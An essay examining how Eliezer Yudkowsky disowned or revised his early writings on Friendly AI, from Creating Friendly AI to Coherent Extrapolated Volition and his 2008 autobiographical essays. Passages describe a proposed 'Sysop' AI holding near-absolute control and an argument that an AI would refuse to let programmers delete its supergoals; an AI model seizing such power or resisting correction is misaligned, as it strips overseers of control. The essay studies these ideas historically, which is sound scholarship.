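On 4 June 2006 Yudkowsky sent several mailing lists drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection the philosopher Nick Bostrom was editing. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, described one of them, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, as "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI". He added, "Any links to _Creating Friendly AI_ should be redirected here."

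The replies confirm who wrote this and when. Bill Hibbard answered the next day, quoting Yudkowsky's sentence about the links word for word and asking him not to criticise ideas that Hibbard had since replaced. The economist Robin Hanson (2006) replied on 10 June in *Two draft papers*. He quoted the opening of the announcement under Yudkowsky's name, with a time that matches the original to the minute after allowing for a three-hour time difference.

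In the announcement, Yudkowsky superseded the old book with an introductory chapter, but he did not say that anything in the book was false. Such a chapter can replace the opening parts of a technical design but not the design itself, and he pointed to no new account of how an AI should correct its own goals. Someone who followed his instruction would have stopped sending beginners to the book without learning whether he still believed in its central mechanism.

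Not everyone followed it. About five years later, the Institute's own FAQ still linked to the book, though the FAQ seemed to have been updated recently. A reader who found the link there started the discussion *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*. Many of the book's own links were dead, including the one to its printable version, and the reader asked whether something ten years old was "even worth reading".

### "Obsolete" or "brand control"

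One commenter answered, "Eliezer says no, but Anissimov disagrees." Michael Anissimov worked for the Institute, so its own staff were divided. Another commenter in *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ* knew "a few SI people" who thought the book made important points found nowhere else, and who preferred its treatment of some points to the one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. This commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that the book was obsolete.

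Another commenter was more definite, and thought it "simplest to just say that it is obsolete", since *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* had largely replaced it, but added that no single paper represented the Institute's thinking. A different commenter wanted everyone to read the book as an attack on the problem from scratch, full of specific suggestions of a kind that writers on machine ethics rarely made, and thought that nobody could understand the motives for the later proposal without it. It was reasonable to call the book obsolete as a guide to the Institute's current plan, but a reader who wants to know how the Institute arrived at that plan needs it.

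The commenter who objected to the warning on the *Singularitarian Principles* also questioned Yudkowsky's motives, accusing him of "brand control". The commenter's other examples were short introductions on the Institute's website and an essay called *Algernon's Law*. The 2006 redirection gives the charge some support, because Yudkowsky was choosing what newcomers would read first. But an author who thought a book was out of date would do the same, and he replaced this one publicly and gave a reason, while the Institute left it online. Nobody in the thread offered evidence that he privately had a higher opinion of the book than he stated.

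The Institute's supporters continued to benefit from the book. In *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, a commenter defended the Institute's academic standing by pointing to Evan Williams, a philosopher at Purdue University. In his dissertation, Williams had named John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and *Creating Friendly AI* as his three inspirations, and had discussed the last at the greatest length. The book's use as a credential gave the Institute a reason not to suppress it, though it does not show that the Institute still accepted the design.

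### The edition without a warning

MIRI later reissued the book as a typeset PDF, probably in 2013 or later. The reference list includes a web page accessed on 24 November 2012, and the title page uses the name the organisation adopted in January 2013. Yudkowsky had asked people to link elsewhere at least six years before this edition.

Creating Friendly AI has no notice on its title page, in its preface or in its version history that it is obsolete. MIRI explained on the title page that it used to be called the Singularity Institute, and whoever prepared the preface updated the contact addresses and pointed some links to archived copies. But the preface still contains the statement that the Institute continues "to solicit comments on Friendly AI". Praise from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler appears above it.

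MIRI, the author's own organisation, made a new copy of *Creating Friendly AI* after the disavowal and left the disavowal out. The old copy of the *Singularitarian Principles*, by contrast, was made before its warning was added and preserved on a mirror site. MIRI was most likely tidying its archive and reproduced the 2001 text as it stood. A reader who finds the file through a search engine will see a MIRI publication under the organisation's current name, with no sign that its author had replaced it.

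### What he kept and what he dropped

Yudkowsky still expected a rapid rise to superintelligence, though he insisted less on the speed. In 2001 he had written of weeks or hours, but in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a 2008 summary of his views, he thought his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. He also still believed that the danger does not come from malice. According to *IABIED Book Review*, a core claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares of MIRI, is that the first superhuman AI would probably have the wrong goals because its makers lacked the competence to give it the right ones.

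That claim conflicts with one of Yudkowsky's main hopes in 2001. He had argued that the better the AI was at correcting errors, the less competent its programmers had to be. He described an AI that could tolerate "ludicrous amounts of programmer error", and suggested that with a good enough design, even an adviser acting on gut instinct might teach it ethics. Later, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he held that a Friendly AI required "deep insight", and that an AI built on shallow insights would improve itself haphazardly until its values became permanently fixed. He no longer expected the AI to correct its makers' misunderstandings. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled that even after he first took Friendly AI seriously, he did not emotionally believe that failure was possible.

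Yudkowsky gave up the plan to build such an AI much later than he gave up the book. In 2001 he expected to be lead researcher "when coding begins on our own AI effort". In 2013, seven years after the redirection, he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it", according to notes kept by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*. A later forum post, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, complains that MIRI's intention to build a Friendly AI itself was common knowledge twelve years earlier and "now requires hard-to-find evidence". The evidence for 2001, at least, is easy to find, because it is in the edition that MIRI reissued.

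Yudkowsky has reversed his position on government policy. In the book's policy chapter headings, he put a minus sign beside regulation and relinquishment (a decision not to develop the technology) and a plus sign beside selective support. MIRI now campaigns for a halt to development.

### The Sysop in 2025

Critics have noticed the reversal. In September 2025, after *The New York Times* profiled Yudkowsky, a blogger called Axio recalled hearing him speak to an audience of five at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001. According to *The Sysop and the Cassandra*, a summary of Axio's post, Yudkowsky proposed a "Sysop", a superhuman AI that would manage civilisation with absolute control. Axio objected that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Axio sees the same absolutism in Yudkowsky's earlier view that one machine must control everything and his current view that any machine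 will kill everyone.

Yudkowsky did describe the Sysop in the book, but as one possible outcome, and he called the discussion of it "a side issue". The Sysop would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space. It would make it physically impossible to kill, harm or alter people without their permission, and would otherwise leave them alone. He answered the charge of dictatorship by arguing that people are right to fear concentrated power because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, but that a properly designed AI would have no such tendency. Axio was remembering a talk from 24 years earlier, and Yudkowsky may have been blunter in person than on the page. But in the book, his answer to the problem of making AI safe was an AI that could correct its own goals, so the book does not support the claim that his answer was universal control.

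Axio's point about the concentration of power is better supported. Yudkowsky wrote that the first superhuman AI would, at least potentially, have "nearly absolute physical power over our world", and that this was unavoidable. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to build the AI before somebody careless does, as long as they also believe that careful programmers can make it benevolent. If they lose that second belief, they have a strong reason to want nobody to build it. The book therefore suggests that Yudkowsky kept his estimate of what such a machine could do but lost his confidence that he knew how to design one, which is a simpler explanation than a taste for absolutes.

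## Two texts disowned only in part: Levels of Organization in General Intelligence and Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky asked people to stop linking to *Creating Friendly AI*, but he disowned only parts of his next two long texts. He no longer accepted *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* as a guide to building AI, but he still accepted it as psychology. He called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* obsolete before he had finished it, yet he was still refining its central idea in 2023.

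### A mind in five levels

In April 2002 Yudkowsky presented *Levels of Organization* as the Singularity Institute's theory of intelligence. The Foresight Institute published his announcement as *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*. In it he joked that everyone had been waiting for science to "cough up a general theory of intelligence" and called the paper the Singularity Institute's "shot at the problem".

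*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divides the mind into five levels, which are code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Someone wondering whether a sofa will fit through a doorway uses all five. The lowest level is code, or in a person the activity of brain cells. Vision, a sensory modality, takes in the sofa and can also picture it standing on end. Concepts such as "sofa" and "narrow" come from past experience. A thought combines concepts into something specific, such as this sofa jammed in that doorway, and deliberation strings thoughts together into a plan.

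He also graded how well a mind's model fits the world. At the lowest grade, the model matches what the senses detect. A better model predicts what they will detect next, and an even better one lets the mind choose between possible futures. At the highest grade, the mind can start from an outcome it wants and work backwards to the actions that would produce it.

Yudkowsky thought earlier AI researchers had failed because they were looking for one simple principle behind intelligence, which he called "physics envy". He compared the mind to a body, which stops working without a heart. He argued from evolution that complex organs have to be nearly universal in a species. If an eye needed five genes, and each occurred independently in 20% of a population, only one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye. He therefore wanted AI researchers to study what separates a human from an amoeba instead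 of what makes one human slightly cleverer than another.

Evolution can't plan ahead, so each part of the human mind had to be useful before general intelligence existed. Programmers can plan, and Yudkowsky expected a successful project to start with a crude but complete mind, then use whatever intelligence that mind had to help build the rest.

### Bad engineering, decent psychology

On his website, Yudkowsky writes that he no longer considers the theory in "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" "useful for building de novo AI" (AI built from scratch), but that it "still stands as a decent hypothesis" about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence. The site's blanket disavowal would include this paper, but his specific comment on it is better evidence of his view, because he must have had the paper's contents in mind.

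The two halves of that verdict are compatible. A psychologist can propose that people build thoughts out of concepts and then look for evidence of it, but a programmer has to make a concept and can't learn how from the name of the level. Yudkowsky had made a similar point against other researchers when he remarked that knowing a bicycle is made of atoms doesn't tell anyone how to build one.

The human mind also has features that exist for historical reasons. Yudkowsky suggested that people may think with their senses partly because the senses already existed when general intelligence began to evolve. If so, an engineer who copies this arrangement may be copying an accident, even if the arrangement is described accurately. He knew of the danger in 2002 and called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template". But he thought that earlier researchers had gone wrong by leaving the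 senses out, and he advised designers to simplify the human plan only with "a healthy dose of anxiety". He judged that most of the human design probably mattered. His later verdict retracts that judgment but not his description of the human mind.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, said more sharply that in 2002 he had been writing about human evolutionary psychology, "though at the time, I thought I was writing about AI". The 2002 announcement supports his account of what he thought. Calling the work evolutionary psychology is also generous, because it turns a design he had given up into a hypothesis that might still be right. He cited no psychological evidence for that hypothesis in either place. Neither half of the verdict covers the paper's third part, on the advantages an AI would have over humans, especially in improving itself.

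### Written in 2002, printed in 2007

Ben Houston, a mailing-list reader, was quoting from a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* by 8 April 2002. Yudkowsky (2002) announced it on 21 April as a chapter in a forthcoming book. The book came out in 2007 under a different title, so at least one online bibliography lists the chapter as Yudkowsky (2007). The abstract in that listing matches the opening of the 2002 abstract, except that it uses "Section" in place of "Part".

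Yudkowsky's website entry describes the book as "now supposed to come out in late 2006". Unless he added the verdict to an older entry, he had stopped believing in the theory as engineering before the book came out. A reader who goes by the printed date would conclude that he still held the theory in 2007, a year after he replaced *Creating Friendly AI*, but he had probably dropped it by then. The chapter is good evidence of what he thought in the spring of 2002, but its publication in 2007 shows only that he let the editors print it, perhaps to keep a promise.

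### What people would want if they knew more

*Creating Friendly AI* was mostly about how an AI could correct its goals, and it was tentative about what those goals should be. Yudkowsky (2004) addressed what they should be in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which he called an update to the part of the theory that defines Friendliness. The forum commenter who thought the essay had largely replaced the book was therefore overstating the case. Yudkowsky thought the hardest problem, harder than defining Friendliness, was to specify any goal that would not wipe out humanity by accident. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

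Coherent Extrapolated Volition starts from a difference between what people ask for and what they want. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky called box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition".

The AI would then extrapolate what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wished to be. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. It concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. The AI would also model people growing up and talking together, since people don't form their values alone.

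These predictions could go wrong, so the AI would track three problems. "Spread" is unpredictability. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as in someone who doesn't want a banana when he has one but complains when he doesn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

Next the AI would look for agreement, weighing how strong and clear preferences were as well as how many people held them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagined an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we could not understand. On that basis, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If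 human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down.

Finally, extrapolated humanity would decide what should replace this procedure. Yudkowsky called the procedure an "initial dynamic", whose purpose was "to ask what solution we want". The programmers would only have to get it right enough to ask that question and understand the answer.

The proposal depends mostly on that last step. But the first version defines what counts as knowing more or being a better person, so two reasonable first versions might produce two different humanities, each satisfied with the procedure that produced it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different starting points might lead to different end states. He suggested that the AI could compare the alternatives and see whether one stood out as best, but the first version would also supply the standard for judging them.

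### Obsolete in two days

At the top of Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky dated his information to May 2004 and joked that it would last until late June, when he planned "to have an unexpected insight". He then added an update saying that the insight had taken two days, but that the text "isn't too far from the mark".

Further down, he explained that he had confused the procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a sketch of a society that might be pleasant to live in. The rules about weighing agreement belonged mainly to the sketch. If they governed the first version, they could trap everyone in it. If 85% of extrapolated humanity wanted to abolish a rule requiring compromise, that rule would force them to compromise with the other 15%, and part of it would survive. He now thought that a strong enough majority should be able to rewrite the procedure completely.

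Here Yudkowsky admits a specific error, and he left the old rules above the correction, where readers can compare the two. He also complained that nothing he had tried to write in the previous three years was still current by the time he published it. In 2004 he could call a text "obsolete" because his thinking had changed within days, so the word alone is poor evidence that he had rejected the text's main idea.

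LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, has a wiki entry called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which used to say that he considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately after publishing it, and that his essay had conflated two purposes. One forum user who remembered this entry wrote that Yudkowsky had "almost immediately disavowed" the proposal, but withdrew the remark when others objected. One objector could not see where the claim about conflation came from. It came from the essay itself, where Yudkowsky wrote that he "was conflating the two purposes". The entry reported this accurately but left out that he had corrected the mistake in the same document and kept the proposal. The latest version of the entry, dated 17 April 2026, no longer contains the passage.

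Yudkowsky had also warned that he might "scrap coherent extrapolated volition entirely in 2005", but he didn't. His website lists the essay directly below *Levels of Organization*, and only *Levels* has a retraction beside it.

### What the Arbital page kept

The fullest later statement is *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* from Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained AI alignment. The copy on LessWrong lists him first among its editors and was last updated on 19 August 2023.

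The central idea is intact. The AI would do what existing people would want if they knew what it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves better, and it would act only where they agreed. Nearly everyone would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, so it should prevent that, but people differ about pizza toppings, so it should leave those alone. The short list of conditions omits people growing up together. The page doesn't explain the omission, which may just be a simplification.

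The plan for when to use the proposal changed much more. In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to carry it out before anyone else built one carelessly. Arbital describes it as a task for a project's second AI. The first should do a limited job that gets humanity out of immediate danger, because an AI with an open-ended mission is harder to make safe and this mission is unusually complicated. Getting it right on the first attempt "seems improbable".

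He also changed his position on fairness. In the 2004 essay he wrote that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". On the later page he considers what to do if 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would happily create artificial beings and mistreat them. His answer is to give the people who contributed to the project an extra vote. Their extrapolated wishes could approve or reject the result for humanity as a whole, but not edit it. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power to. A second rejection would shut the AI down.

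In 2023 Yudkowsky added a signed correction. The page had suggested protecting strongly felt minority views through a kind of parliament, an idea of Bostrom's in which members bargain over the outcome. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of the proposal on LessWrong, had pointed out a flaw. If bargaining fails in Bostrom's version, a randomly chosen member becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of members want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. With heaven worth 1 and nothing worth 0, the lottery is worth

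0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to everyone else, which is worse than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand every resource in exchange for not doing harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the lottery. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not smart enough to carry out the proposal, and that it "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing anyways".

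He had kept the ideal and stopped trusting anyone, himself included, to put it into practice.

### "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer"

Around the same time, Yudkowsky wrote a recruiting page for the team that was to build the Institute's AI. In *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (July 2017), Jeff Kaufman wrote that one of the machine learning researchers he had been talking to about the risks of superintelligence said the page was clearly the work of a crank. Kaufman himself had at first taken it for a parody.

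The passages he copied help explain the reaction. Yudkowsky wrote that he was "tempted to say that a doctorate in AI would be negatively useful", but that he would not hold anyone's "reckless youth" against them. He said there might be a few places for "nongeniuses", with fierce competition for them. He admitted that much of the page was there "for the express purpose of scaring people away", but insisted it was true to the best of his knowledge.

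The researcher already had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky, and one person's reaction is weak evidence of what the profession thinks. Kaufman also noted that the page was much easier to judge than Yudkowsky's more recent work, which may be why it came up. Its tone shows how Yudkowsky regarded academic AI research when he still expected to build AI himself, but not whether the Institute's theories were sound.

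Kaufman dates the page to 2003, just outside the website's cut-off of 2002. The date is uncertain, because a forum user placed it around 2002 and Yudkowsky apparently answered "Yup". In the same reply, he explained that the page had named Java as the likely programming language because he had expected to need a far larger program. He had since decided that "AI is not a coding problem". Elsewhere in the discussion, readers described how the page had discouraged them from approaching the Institute. Yudkowsky said that it needed updating and that he had not looked at it in a long while. He also said that it applied only to the final programming team, not to everyone who wanted to work there.

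In 2017, Kaufman asked Yudkowsky whether he was retracting the page or saw it as a scientist might see an old paper whose conclusions no longer seemed great. Yudkowsky skimmed it and said his view was more like the scientist's. He had changed his mind about Java and the size of the program, but he did not take back the demand for geniuses or the remark about doctorates.

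## Yudkowsky's blanket disavowal and his 2008 account of his own mistakes

Yudkowsky gave Kaufman a specific answer about the recruiting page, but he has disowned most of his early work only by giving a cut-off date. At least three versions of this disavowal have appeared on his website, and the date varies between them. In September 2008 he wrote a series of essays about how he had gone wrong, which give a much better idea of the beliefs he wanted to disown.

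### Three wordings

On his homepage, Yudkowsky tells readers to regard anything "from 2001 or earlier" as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". He adds, "I do not share his opinions." Another version of the notice survives because a reader copied it from the homepage into a question for him. It began "Most of my old writing is horrifically obsolete", gave the same 2001 cut-off, and continued, "2002-2003 is an iffy call." On the site's page about the Singularity, Yudkowsky calls everything "dated 2002 or earlier" completely obsolete.

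None of the three has a date. The reader probably copied the second wording before September 2008, because someone answered the reader's question by recommending one of that month's essays and joked about having "information from the future". The homepage mentions both LessWrong and MIRI, so he or someone else has edited it since January 2013. The Singularity page also uses the name MIRI, but it describes a book as due in "late 2006", so he probably wrote much of the page that year or earlier.

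The most likely order is therefore the Singularity page, then the "iffy" wording, then the present homepage. If that is right, Yudkowsky first disowned his 2002 work, then had doubts about it, and finally stopped mentioning it. The order is far from certain, because he could have changed any sentence on these pages without changing the others. He may also never have compared the pages, and on the homepage he admits that he needs "to get around to reorganizing this website".

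The choice of wording matters for two of the five texts below.

| Text | Date | "2001 or earlier" | "2001 or earlier", with 2002–2003 "iffy" | "2002 or earlier" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Plan to Singularity* | January 2000 | Disowned | Disowned | Disowned |
| *Creating Friendly AI* | June 2001 | Disowned | Disowned | Disowned |
| *Singularity Fun Theory* | January 2002 | Not disowned | Doubtful | Disowned |
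| *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* | April 2002 (draft) | Not disowned | Doubtful | Disowned |
| *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* | May 2004 | Not disowned | Not disowned | Not disowned |

Yudkowsky makes exceptions for both of the 2002 texts on the same page where he calls them completely obsolete. He defends *Levels of Organization* as psychology. He also lists an essay called "A Theory of Fun" among his current work, above the heading "Older Essays". Its description matches the opening questions of *Singularity Fun Theory*, which he dated 25 January 2002. He was probably thinking of his AI designs when he chose the cut-off, and forgot that it also covered an essay on whether eternal life would be boring.

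"Completely" is too strong even for the texts covered by all three wordings of his disavowal. On the Singularity page, Yudkowsky argues that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because the present Gandhi doesn't want anyone killed. He concludes that minds able to modify themselves precisely will tend to keep the goals they started with. In *Creating Friendly AI* he had used the same reasoning to explain why an AI would refuse to let a programmer delete one of its supergoals.

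*Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a LessWrong list compiled by someone else, sets a later cutoff than Yudkowsky did. It says that "everything on AI before 2006 is now obsolete" because the field moves quickly. That would include *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, whose central idea Yudkowsky was still refining in 2023. The explanation also suggests that the old texts are just technically outdated, when the main problem with the earliest ones, by his own account, was a mistake about morality.

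### "A different person"

Calling your younger self a different person may just mean that you have changed your mind. It can also be a way to refuse responsibility for what you wrote, since people don't have to answer for someone else's writing.

The sentence "I do not share his opinions" supports the first reading. So does the rest of the homepage, where Yudkowsky introduces "One Eliezer Yudkowsky", who writes about rationality, and "The other", who works on AI. He is describing one man with two interests, so splitting himself into several people is partly a habit of style.

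Just before the disavowal, Yudkowsky explains that his parents were early adopters of technology and that he has been online "since a rather young age". This appeal to youth is reasonable for an essay he published at seventeen, but less convincing for *Creating Friendly AI*, which he published at twenty-one, when the charity he had co-founded was inviting donations towards building a superhuman AI.

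Still, Yudkowsky does more than say he doesn't share the opinions. He also tells readers how to treat the texts, and anyone who follows the instruction will leave his early predictions out when judging his later ones. The disavowal confused one reader in the discussion under the *Timeline* list. When a commenter asked why the list left out "Barney vs. the Federation", a story from Yudkowsky's early teens, this reader replied that another person with the same name had written it. The commenter pointed to the author's middle name and the date, and the reader then admitted to having taken "his attempt to distance himself from his youthful indiscretions" too literally.

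The 2008 essays are better evidence of his attitude to responsibility. In them, too, he splits himself into characters such as Eliezer1997 and Eliezer2000. But in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he switches to the first person when he assigns blame. He writes, "I had proposed and intended to build the gun", and says he also meant to load it and put it to his own head. He refuses to say that he almost destroyed the world, because that would exaggerate his importance. He also refuses to console himself with the fact that he never had any code to run.

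A reader of one of the essays urged Yudkowsky to accept that he, not "some strange entity", had made the mistakes. Yudkowsky replied that you should be able to "declare yourself a different and improved person", but only after meeting a standard that forces you to work at improving. So by "a different person" he most likely meant that he disagreed with his younger self and had become a better thinker. The website gives no evidence of this improvement, and the reader who copied out the second wording had good reason to ask which ideas were invalid and what had replaced them.

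### The argument he remembered

The LessWrong Wiki page *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* lists eleven posts in the autobiographical series. The LessWrong repost *[SEQ RERUN] The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* dates the original post to 19 September 2008. Yudkowsky published *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* eleven days later.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructs an argument he says he held in 1997. As in his FAQ on the meaning of life, he set aside the possibility that life was meaningless, because then no choice could be a mistake. People had argued about the meaning of life for thousands of years without success, so if there was one, he reasoned, they needed a superintelligence to find it.

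This also gave him a reply to anyone who feared that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity. If wiping out humanity was right, nobody should object, and if nothing was right or wrong, the objector had no grounds to oppose the project or anything else.

The reply leaves out the possibility of a superintelligence that could work out what is right but has no interest in doing it. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought of "should" as a force that would move any mind that understood it, and had never noticed that this was an assumption. A reader later explained the error to someone else by imagining a superintelligence that always acts to maximise value, with a gnome at the start of its decision procedure who changes "maximise" to "minimise". The superintelligence is still as intelligent as before, but it now does the opposite of what is right.

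He also found a fault in the mathematics. In 1997 he had taken "life is meaningless" to mean that every outcome has a value of zero, but the argument works just as well if every outcome has a value of 100. Suppose there is a probability q that life is meaningless, in which case every outcome has the same value, u. This possibility adds q × u to the expected value of building a superintelligence and the same amount to the expected value of not building one, so the two cancel whatever u is. The argument therefore needs all outcomes to be equal in value, which is false if people care about staying alive even though no argument could make every possible mind care.

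Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an objective morality, in which case the superintelligence achieves something worth 1. In the other 90% of cases it kills everyone, which the people concerned would count as a loss of 1. If the second case drops out, building it is worth

0.1 × 1 = 0.1

and he should go ahead. If it stays in, the result is

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8

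and he should not.

When people doubted that logic alone could produce an "ought", Yudkowsky answered by grouping morality with two other mysteries, consciousness and why anything exists at all. He thought the three were probably connected and beyond human understanding, and that they might involve unknown physics. He therefore treated his own confusion as another reason to build a superintelligence, which could resolve it. In 2008 he drew the lesson that "You cannot manipulate confusion."

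### How it came apart

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky dates his first doubt to 2000. It occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He could have dismissed this on his own premises, since in a meaningless world nobody has a duty to respect preferences. But those people would have a reason to support a rival project, and he could not bear the idea of factions fighting over the Singularity.

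He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Institute and "would probably prefer not to die". He believed people who helped him out of altruism should not have cause to regret it. He considered the possibility that Atkins would never find out, but rejected it, partly because he expected to fail a lie detector test if anyone invented a reliable one. So he began to design a fallback morality, which programmers could write into the AI in case it did not discover the real one. He credits his later progress to the practice this gave him in specifying a morality in technical detail, which he had not had to do before.

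In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky says that in 2001 he treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan. This let him admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and then a 20% chance, without ever admitting a large mistake. Each time, he repaired the arguments for his main plan and kept it. He still wanted to start coding as soon as the Institute had the money. In 2008, he thought he should have stopped and re-examined everything he had built on the old assumption.

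Yudkowsky says the change that finally broke the plan came after he drafted *Levels of Organization* in 2002. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls that a reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether his proposed AI was too much like a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that people probably could not engineer a "Completely Alien Mind Design", because they would not understand it while building it.

Yudkowsky changed his mind while writing a science-fiction story, which was still unfinished in 2008. In its plot, a physical effect forced a particular outcome by arranging the events before it, without any thinking. He already knew of two other things that produce very specific results, natural selection and human intelligence, and with this third example he saw what they had in common. Each squeezes the future into a small part of what is possible. He called this optimisation, and a process can do it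 without wanting anything in the human sense.

On this view, a superintelligence would shape the world to fit whatever goal it had, and its intelligence would not lead it to do what was right. Yudkowsky reexamined his 1997 design and concluded that, to the extent it was coherent, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as "computers without programs to run". An AI that gathers resources until it learns the meaning of life will never stop if there is no meaning to learn.

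In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dates this realisation to late 2002. He concluded that he was not ready to write code, and that running the most careful project in the world would not save him if its design was wrong. He had worried about rivals finishing first, but now he saw the problem itself as a "sheer blank wall" that he had to climb whether or not anyone else was trying.

### Beside the post of September 1998

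Yudkowsky wrote these essays largely from memory. "Don't ask me to read my old writings; that's too much pain", he wrote in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, and he warned that he did not trust how he was piecing the argument together. Psychologists have found that people's memories of their past opinions drift towards their present ones. He sent *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* to a mailing list on 7 September 1998, four days before he turned nineteen. It is a good test of his memory because he wrote it in the middle of the period he was trying to remember.

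Yudkowsky remembered his central belief accurately. In 1998 he did expect the Powers to be ethical, and he thought the case for the Singularity held whether or not life had meaning. He even remembered the phrase "best guess". In 1998 he had written of his "best-guess dedication to the Singularity", and in 2008 he described his mistake as "thinking that saying 'best guess' excused anything". This accuracy is impressive if he really had not reread the post.

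The essays also fit a text from closer to the turning point. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action*, he says that even in 2002 he was not sure the 1997 plan would have failed, which would explain why he told a newcomer in January 2002 that the FAQ was only "a bit obsolete". The harsher verdict on the FAQ that C2 Wiki reports would then date from after the realisation.

His account of the danger is less accurate. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action*, he says he formed his early attitudes on the assumption that any movement towards superintelligence was "a pure good without a hint of danger". But in the 1998 post he was willing to accept that his work might earn him nothing except a painful death, and that the people he loved and everyone else might die the same way. He thought superhuman AI might kill everyone and wanted it anyway, though someone who had read only the later essay would conclude that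 he had thought it was safe.

The two are compatible if "danger" means the danger of a bad result. In 1998 he thought that if ethical Powers killed humanity, they would have a good reason. He listed the possibilities as pairs: life has meaning or it does not, human life has meaning or it does not, people will be upgraded or they will die. He believed he had accepted "all the darkest alternatives", but he had left out the one that horrified him four years later, in which a superintelligence destroys everything of value and replaces it with nothing worthwhile. The post is therefore good evidence for the blind spot he describes in 2008, even though it contradicts his account of how cheerful he was.

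In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky claims that the possibility of failure was never emotionally real to him, which is harder to test. In 1998 he wrote that he could accept every possibility, including human extinction, and could therefore evaluate arguments for and against the Singularity "calmly and without worry". This doesn't show whether he had truly come to terms with the death of everyone he loved or was a teenager to whom it was not real. His later explanation is plausible, but no one else can confirm it.

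The essays also leave out some of his reasons. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* presents the argument almost as a proof, with extinction as an objection to be answered. In 1998 he relied at least as much on consolation. Every earlier generation had died, he wrote, and humanity was certain to die within a billion years. Some generation would eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, so there was no point in putting off the choice. He also thought that what humanity created might give meaning to its dead ancestors. Finding a gap in an expected-value calculation does not refute these reasons, because they are judgments about what is worth dying for.

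Yudkowsky's essays present his change mainly as the correction of an error about minds and morality, and he says that his "ultimate flaw" was not his enthusiasm for technology or for intelligence. Yet in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he says that his "childhood technophilia finally broke" when he saw the error. The 1998 post suggests that his values changed as well as his beliefs, because a person who would accept the death of humanity for the sake of something greater needs more than a correction about how goals work to give up the project.

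The 1998 post is also an earlier disavowal of the same kind. Yudkowsky wrote that two years before, his philosophy had been "still obeying me instead of vice versa", and that he could now evaluate arguments without distorting them to avoid unwelcome conclusions. In 2008 he made much the same criticism of his 1998 self. He is unfair to himself when he claims that he "hadn't been updating" for six years before late 2002, because in 1998 he did change his mind about whether people would survive. He kept the plan anyway, which is the pattern he describes in *Fighting a Rearguard Action* and places in 2001. The 2008 essays have a clear advantage over the 1998 post because they identify a missing step that readers can check, while the post offered little more than his assurance that he had stopped rationalising.

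### Reasons and dates that do not quite match

In the essays, one small doubt leads to a contingency plan and then to collapse. Texts from 2000 and 2001 complicate this account in two places.

The first is the reason he stopped relying on objective morality. In 2008 he said it was the thought that people such as Atkins would not want to die. In *Creating Friendly AI*, written only about a year after the event, he gave a different reason, that a mind might need some starting content to find an objective morality even if one existed. Both thoughts may have influenced him. But the 2008 version, with its loyal funder and lie detector, makes a much better story than the technical point about design he gave in 2001, so someone who wanted to know which came first should give more weight to the book.

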